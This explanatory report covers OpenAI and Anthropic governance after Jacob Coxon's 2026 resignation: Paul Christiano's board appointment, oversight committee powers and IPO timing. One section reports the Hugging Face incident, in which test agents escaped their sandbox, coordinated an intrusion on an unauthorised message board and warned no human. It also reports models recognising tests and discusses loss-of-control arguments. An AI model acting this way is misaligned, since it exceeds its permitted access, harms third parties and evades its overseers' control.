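# OpenAI and Anthropic after Jacob Coxon's resignation: board appointments, outside evaluators and stock market listings, September to December 2026

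## How OpenAI and Anthropic were governed, and why Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and from 2026 at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, adding that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and "gambling with our lives". Within four days OpenAI had appointed an outside safety researcher to the board of the nonprofit that controls it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Within the same four days Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

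The resignation may not have caused the events that followed it. Both companies had spent the summer under pressure over safety, and they may have been preparing some of their September announcements before Coxon resigned.

### What Coxon accused the companies of

Coxon's seven-post thread criticizes the race between the companies more than any single act of negligence. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express this fear in private but speak more calmly to the press. By his account, many OpenAI staff kept building because they had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic staff understood the stakes well but believed that no rival would act responsibly, and that they therefore had to build such systems first.

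Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch on its own authority. He objected especially to rushing alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argued that anyone who did this would need extraordinary confidence that there was no better option.

Coxon proposed agreements among American AI companies on pacing (slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up) and possibly a temporary ban on improving capabilities, to head off a global race. He also urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. He did not ask for a new director, outside evaluators or a delay to anyone's share sale. The steps the companies took that week are relevant to his complaint about private decision-making, but he had proposed none of them.

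Coxon told the news site Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon worried a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Coxon added that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive inside Anthropic and helped justify pressing on. He said he resigned because of the pressure to race and because models had become harder to monitor and now routinely recognise when someone is testing them.

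The interview also addressed the suspicion that talk of extinction is a form of advertising. Coxon left Anthropic with no shares, because he had been there four months and employees must stay six before they own any. He therefore did not stand to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares. Critics focused more on his short stay. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, recorded claims that it had lasted only six weeks, and pointed out that Coxon's job was pretraining, not alignment.

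### How far the posts spread, and who replied

Coxon's resignation drew a far larger audience than any earlier one of its kind. The posts passed 100 million views overnight and 115 million by the evening of 9 September. Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million on 10 September, and by 13 September paddo counted 169 million for the first post alone. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the resignation with two earlier departures. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

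Colleagues still at Anthropic replied the same night and agreed with Coxon. The most consequential reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted him as saying that Coxon was correct, that staff did "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

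These replies are good evidence of what senior people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence for the 10% figure, which is one person's estimate. Hubinger also attached a qualification that many retellings dropped. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he rated the risk from current models as low and was concerned about systems that surpass human abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly clarified that Coxon had called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake.

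The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was less convinced by the forecasts. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies shared his views, but considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thought cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks were better subjects. He also doubted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, would speed progress as much as people inside the companies expect. He expected human bottlenecks to remain, along with the models' weaknesses in intuition and creativity.

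Paddo and Lambert differ on why this resignation spread when others had not. Paddo credits the replies, because a resignation is one person's claim and serving colleagues had confirmed this one within hours. Lambert thinks a summer of startling AI news had already primed the public, and notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before posting. By paddo's account, the newspaper published 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Lambert considers this ordinary press work, not a conspiracy, and doubts that anyone involved expected such a large audience. The two explanations are compatible, but Lambert's matters more for judging what the resignation caused. If the public was already primed to listen to Coxon, the companies had reason to reassure it even before the resignation.

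Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders had been working on the bill before Coxon resigned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not respond until the weekend. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Paddo objects that Amodei agreed only with Coxon's diagnosis. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving capabilities, but Amodei had written on 12 September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

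### The Hugging Face incident

In his thread Coxon cited the "Hugging Face attack" as a warning shot that had made agreements between companies more likely. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped to the internet and used a previously unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff did not know for several days, as Perrigo (2026) recounted in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, later examined the records with a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated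 over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. An anonymous explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, reports from METR's data that 1,206 agents had some connection with the incident, that the records of roughly 700 showed signs of taking part in the attack, and that METR found no evidence that any of them had tried to warn a human. The message board had come back after a wipe, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and to models that resorted to illegitimate strategies when a task was hard. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation run, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI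 says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations. At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the US government to support "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were publicly warning about where the technology was heading. Because the companies had already begun to act, it is harder to attribute their later actions to the resignation alone.

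### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. It took its present structure on 28 October 2025, when it completed a reorganisation negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the work that people do, benefits all of humanity.

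The reorganisation left the Foundation with about 26% of the shares, Microsoft with about 27%, and employees and other investors with the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The OpenAI Foundation has special rights to appoint and remove every member of the for-profit's board, though it holds only about a quarter of the shares. In an ordinary company, that stake would give it about a quarter of the votes for directors. Microsoft initially held slightly more shares but has no comparable power. Formally, then, the Foundation's board has final control over who runs OpenAI.

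Oversight was difficult in practice because the two boards had almost the same members. When the reorganisation took effect, Altman and all but one of the other Foundation directors also sat on the for-profit's board, so they were supervising a board to which they belonged. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who attends the for-profit board's meetings as an observer. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that oversees safety and can hold back a new model.

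Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached conditions that address this overlap. By late October 2026, a year after the reorganisation, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the for-profit's board. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, under which directors must balance the two.

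Early in 2026 OpenAI sold a large block of new shares to buyers including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which reduced the percentage held by earlier owners, including the Foundation. The Foundation kept its power over the board because that power comes from its special rights, not the size of its holding. By September the deadline for a second separate director was weeks away, so OpenAI had a reason to look for a Foundation director that autumn whether or not anyone resigned from Anthropic.

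Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the nonprofit that can slow the company down grows richer when the company does well. Anthropic's founders tried to avoid this arrangement.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, which has since presented itself as more cautious than OpenAI. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent but, like OpenAI Group, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

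This legal form allows directors to put the company's purpose ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and in a private company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that means a few very large investors, who are unlikely to object to directors favoring profit.

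The second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023. The trustees own no stake in the company. They choose their own successors, after consulting Anthropic, and serve one-year terms. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect one of five. That number rose in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money, until the Trust could elect a majority.

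The Trust's choices gained a majority on Anthropic's board in the spring of 2026. Jay Kreps, a software executive, had joined as the Trust's choice in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. The appointments of Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, gave the Trust's choices four of the seven seats. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, held two of the others.

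The Trust influences Anthropic through the directors it elects. It is entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, but it does not manage the company, and the directors it elects owe the same legal duties as any others. If the trustees disliked a decision to train or release a model, their main recourse would be to choose different directors.

Anthropic's founding documents also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what the company calls failsafe provisions. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic's 2023 description gave no figures for these thresholds, and critics argued that outsiders could not tell how secure the Trust was without them. The Trust's security depends on who holds the voting shares, which a stock market listing can change.

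Anthropic can more easily undo commitments it makes to itself. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry. Its September promise about outside evaluators was also voluntary.

### What a stock market listing involves

Both companies were preparing for an initial public offering (IPO) when Coxon resigned, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted, and Anthropic was closer to holding one. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, the process has several stages and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

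A company usually starts by confidentially submitting a draft prospectus to the SEC. The prospectus, part of a filing called Form S-1, describes the company's finances, its governance and the risks to investors. SEC staff send comments and the company revises the draft, sometimes over several rounds, before the public sees it. The company must then publish the filing at least 15 days before its executives begin the roadshow, a series of meetings to pitch the shares to large investors. Once the SEC declares the filing effective, the company and its banks set a price and sell the shares. The SEC reviews whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the company is a good or safe investment.

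Throughout this time, which lawyers call the quiet period, the law limits what the company may say. Before the public filing it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. The company may announce the bare fact that it plans a sale, hold private talks with large investors and keep releasing the kind of factual business information it has released before. If it breaks the rules, the sale may be delayed and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

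Selling shares to the public is awkward for an AI company whose senior staff discuss human extinction on X. *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, published by The Information, suggested that Hubinger's statement could complicate Anthropic's offering. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the prospectus contains a serious misstatement or leaves out something important, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable. If a prospectus played down a danger that the company's head of alignment science had described publicly, a buyer who lost money would have an obvious argument.

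After the listing, the company answers to many more people and must publish regular financial reports. A sharp fall in its share price often brings a lawsuit. New shareholders may receive votes, although a company can issue classes of shares with few votes or none, and the prospectus must disclose this. Listing also lowers the threshold for suing a public benefit corporation over neglect of its purpose. In a listed company, shareholders who together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue. A listing therefore exposes directors to investors who want faster growth, but it also makes it easier for investors who want the stated purpose taken seriously, usually a much smaller group, to bring a case.

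### The steps from 8 to 12 September 2026

- 8 September: Coxon resigns from Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks back him on X the same night.
- 9 September: Coxon tells Axios that he left before owning any Anthropic shares. Sanders says he will introduce a bill to pause AI development.
- By 12 September: OpenAI appoints Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Altman rules out a listing in 2026.
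- 12 September: Amodei publishes the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic undertakes to admit outside evaluators.

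## Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation board

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would join its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was becoming a director of both organizations, but the Foundation's announcement contradicts this, and Christiano mentioned only joining the nonprofit's board.

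Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the committee's work. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The same day, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

### Christiano's career

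Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The first model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method to turn a system that only continued text into ChatGPT.

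After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. The center's evaluation team later became METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. In 2023 Anthropic named Christiano one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He gave up that seat in 2024 to join the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. With his OpenAI appointment, he has held formal oversight positions at both companies that Coxon accused. OpenAI did not mention the Anthropic role in its announcement.

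In government he worked on testing the most advanced models, including for abilities that matter to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks those tests revealed.

### The argument of his statement

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) explains why he thinks the danger of losing control of AI has become acute. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

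The argument begins with the automation of AI research, which OpenAI had predicted it might be able to achieve fully within 18 months. Christiano was less certain and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement in training or algorithms also makes the systems better researchers and increases their number, so they can find the next improvement sooner. This feedback loop could be kept in check because each advance may be harder to find than the last, and because experiments need computing power, which is limited.

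Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought it suggested the loop might overcome both obstacles. If so, the first six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models still use. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Lambert, who expects human bottlenecks to remain, would reject the argument at this step.

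Companies train AI agents using reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An agent trained this way may come to pursue the score, or something that usually accompanied a high score, instead of what its designers wanted. It could then have reason to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what it had done. Christiano wrote that this had long seemed possible in theory and that recent public incidents suggested it was "not just a theoretical possibility".

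He did not name the incidents, but they probably included the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in is good evidence that agents will break rules and attack other people's computers to complete a difficult task. It is weaker evidence that they would try to keep power after the task was over, and a permanent loss of control would probably require that.

Christiano argued that developers can catch a misbehaving agent and retrain it while progress is gradual, but that rapid acceleration would make alignment technically harder and failures more damaging. He expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that in that case "most people could die".

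In a footnote, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said he gave these numbers to state his beliefs and convey roughly how large he thinks the problem is. He did not claim to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates". Taken at face value, the figures imply that the yearly risk rises from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is not directly comparable, because it was for AI killing all humans.

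Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. He also thinks developers could do much on their own by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risks and safeguards, and working towards common safety standards. Coxon had called for similar coordination but had decided to leave the industry's leading companies, while Christiano joined one because he believed it could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

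### The committee's members and powers

The Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory group to the full board, and its first members were Taylor, Altman and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it stronger powers in a resolution dated 15 September.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, listed the committee's four members as Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and, according to Inside Philanthropy, is the only director left from the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023. Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive, and Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency. If all four remained in September 2026, Christiano became the fifth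 member and the second, after Kolter, without a seat on the for-profit's board.

Much of what outsiders know about the committee's powers comes from the agreements under which two state attorneys general let OpenAI reorganise in October 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection in return for similar commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises. Under these agreements:

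- The committee oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models, across the Foundation and the companies it controls.
- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The for-profit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. This term appears in the California memorandum.
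- The committee's chair, as an observer at the for-profit, must receive the same information as its directors.

The agreements also protect the committee from some kinds of pressure. The rule that the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues applies to the committee's decisions too. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The for-profit must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

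The committee has used its power over releases. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of the reorganisation, called this encouraging but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why.

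### Training and internal use

The committee's power to stop a model is clearest at release. Both agreements name "halting the release of models" as the strongest measure available to the committee, and neither mentions stopping a training run or barring OpenAI's own staff from using a model. Its power may also cover training and internal use. The committee's oversight extends to "model development", which ordinarily includes training, and its approval right may extend just as far. The scope of its power depends on the contract between the Foundation and the for-profit and on the board's 2024 resolution. When Not For Private Gain wrote its review, OpenAI had published neither document and had not explained which decisions it counts as concerning "safety and security".

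The committee's authority is unclear in cases like the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test and mainly through a model that OpenAI had not released. A veto over public releases would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

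OpenAI's written safety policies do not settle the matter either. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, also covers models used internally and calls for development to stop when a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. A staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, is responsible for judging whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework dates from April 2025, before the reorganisation, and does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to comply with California and European rules. Violating it can bring penalties under California law, but it applies largely to models used outside the company.

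OpenAI's next major model, Astra, exposed another weakness in these policies. The company judged that Astra had critical hacking abilities before writing the safeguards that the framework was supposed to set out for such a model. On 18 August it promised to add safeguards and update the framework. It released Astra about two weeks later, the week before Christiano's appointment, so he had no part in that decision.

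### Whether one member can make a difference

The argument for appointing Christiano is his expertise. The committee decides largely on technical evidence from the company it supervises, so it needs members who can tell when a test is weak or a conclusion goes too far. Christiano has developed methods for training AI models and has evaluated models for the government. His judgment could matter most when a model has passed OpenAI's thresholds and the committee must decide whether the thresholds missed something. He can have some influence without a majority because a request for more data can delay a release by itself, as Kolter's testimony showed. He could also resign, and Coxon's departure had recently shown OpenAI how much attention a resignation over safety can attract.

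Critics of OpenAI's structure had doubted the Foundation's independence long before Christiano joined its board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the for-profit. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays weakens that claim, but it is hard to know by how much without details. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported a more specific objection from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the reorganisation. Hedley welcomed the committee's power to halt releases, but argued that the Foundation's right to dismiss the for-profit's directors meant much less when the two boards were nearly identical.

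Christiano's arrival changes these numbers only slightly. He has one of five votes on the committee and one of about eleven on the Foundation's board, where most of the other members also sit on the for-profit's board. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. When Taylor testified in the Musk case, he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the for-profit was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

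Christiano's reputation may help OpenAI more than his vote constrains it. He tried to guard against this by refusing to endorse the company and asking the public to judge it by results that outsiders can verify. The committee's work is hard to judge this way. In 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The public learned about the two delays only because Kolter later had to testify in court.

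Christiano's appointment added knowledge to a committee that already had considerable legal power, but gave it no new authority. The committee appeared to lack its own staff and a clear right to intervene before release. Christiano can press for both. The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board overrule the company on the resources it needs, but he would have to persuade a majority made up largely of people who also direct the company.

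### The government post

Early reports disagreed about whether Christiano was leaving the government. Axios described his work there in the past tense, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) called him the former head of the agency that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation described him in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and explained how he would handle conflicts in that job, so he was keeping the post when OpenAI announced the appointment.

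Christiano did not run the center. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a director who lost the job within days in April and a successor who resigned a few months later, leaving the head of the center's parent institute in charge. The mistake may come from Christiano's earlier title, head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

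To limit the conflict of interest, Christiano agreed to recuse himself in his government role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second restriction protected OpenAI's competitors, because otherwise a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board could have examined their unreleased models for the government. It also meant that the center, which has a budget of only $10 million a year and had already lost staff, could no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators for its main task.

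The announcement did not resolve other conflicts of interest. The Foundation did not say whether Christiano could work on a federal standard for all AI developers, which would affect OpenAI without being specifically about it. Nor did it say whether he would step aside at OpenAI when the committee discussed the center's tests of the company's models. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch report republished by Ammon News, predicted that the arrangement would do little to calm fears about the industry's influence on policy. Financial News reported criticism that AI companies recruit officials to shape regulation.

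### When OpenAI arranged the appointment

Neither OpenAI nor Christiano said when they had first discussed the appointment. The announcement came one day after Coxon resigned, but OpenAI was already weeks away from its deadline to appoint a second Foundation director who was not on the for-profit's board. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, so they did not help it meet that requirement.

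Christiano's appointment satisfied the condition as Delaware worded it, but California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. OpenAI's *Our structure* similarly described a Foundation director who would "transition" to serving only there. Not For Private Gain read the clause less strictly and, shortly before the appointment, urged OpenAI to name a second nonprofit-only director with expertise in oversight.

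The details of the announcement also suggest earlier preparation. OpenAI had to recruit a serving federal adviser, settle how he would withdraw from part of his government work and agree on his role as an observer at the for-profit, which it is unlikely to have done in a day. The OpenAI Foundation connected the appointment to its commitments from 2025, and neither its announcement nor Christiano's statement mentioned Coxon. The resignation may have led OpenAI to announce the appointment sooner than planned, but it probably did not lead OpenAI to choose Christiano.

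## Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment, Altman said that the company would not hold an IPO in 2026. He was speaking to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, in an interview on 11 September that the magazine published the next day. He gave safety as his reason, but OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 since June, when people involved in its discussions were more concerned with its valuation and the stock market.

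### The *Fortune* interview

Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman told Shontell safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". When Shontell pressed him on the year, he answered, "I would say not 2026". He said OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quoted him as saying he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

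Altman was less definite about 2027. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, wrote that the IPO would not happen until that year, while Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, thought it might come even later. Altman said that OpenAI would list when the business was ready, and that the timing also depended on "what the moment is like in society with this technology". In the remarks *Fortune* quoted, he set no safety test that OpenAI would have to pass before listing.

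Altman also answered Coxon's main charge, telling Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. He hinted at a pact between AI companies to slow down.

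Altman presented the delay as the kind of decision that OpenAI's unusual structure is meant to allow. He said the company had put up with that structure for years because it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

On paper, the Foundation's power over the board and the mission-only rule for safety decisions give OpenAI that freedom. Neither protection depends on OpenAI staying private, so if they are strong enough to let OpenAI defy its shareholders, they should still work after an IPO, provided OpenAI keeps them. If Altman thinks OpenAI has to stay private to put safety first, he presumably expects a listing to bring pressures that the structure cannot block, such as a falling share price.

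### OpenAI's plans before the interview

Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had disagreed for months about when to list. Rolfes (2026) reconstructed the argument from press reports in *OpenAI*, an analyst note for the data firm PitchBook. Friar had favoured 2027 since October 2025, and by spring she was citing the size of OpenAI's spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company. Altman was planning to list as early as September 2026. In public he was less eager, saying in December 2025 that he did not know whether OpenAI would list the following year and that it was "wonderful to be a private company" (Fortune, 2025).

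On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Altman told staff that week to expect a listing within a year. He added that the faster AI seemed likely to start improving itself, the stronger the case for delay, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year the Information reports*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* reported that he thought the world might change in surprising ways and that a private company might cope better. He also thought the cost of computing power could bring the listing forward.

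A few days later SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, sold shares at $135 each and raised about $85 billion in what was then the largest IPO in history. By Rolfes's figures, the price passed $225 within three trading days, then fell to about $153 by 25 June. Investors who bought in the offering were still up 13%, but those who bought at the peak had lost about a third of their money.

On 25 June *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the story, OpenAI's advisers had told Altman he could wait until 2027 to list at a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner for less, and he had refused to lower the target. The advisers had watched SpaceX's shares fall and doubted that individual investors would pay so much for OpenAI. Technology shares were also volatile, and Ma noted that the markets were still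 unsettled in September, after renewed fighting in the Iran war had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts.

The $1 trillion target was about 17% above OpenAI's latest private valuation of $852 billion. That figure, from March, combined a $730 billion valuation with the $122 billion that investors had committed.

OpenAI had enough money to delay a listing. Rolfes counted $181.2 billion in equity raised since the company's founding, though that total includes money already spent, and found no loan terms that would force it to list. OpenAI had used up $8 billion of cash in 2025 and expected to use about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. On those forecasts, the money committed in March alone would cover its operating losses into 2028, not counting data centres and other investments. Rolfes thought OpenAI could also borrow, but this would add fixed repayments when the company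 was already losing money.

Friar repeated the 2027 date on 19 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, when she told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). In his interview, Altman ruled out an earlier listing.

### From the interview to December

Within days of the interview, OpenAI was in early talks to sell more shares privately at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported. OpenAI at first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round. In *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, Dina (2026) reported that people familiar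 with the talks described the money as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO.

AI shares fell sharply at the end of that month. Some investors reduced their commitments, and OpenAI cut its fundraising goal to $20 billion. It had secured about $11 billion by then, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). In early December, it was still struggling to complete the round.

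OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 4 November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

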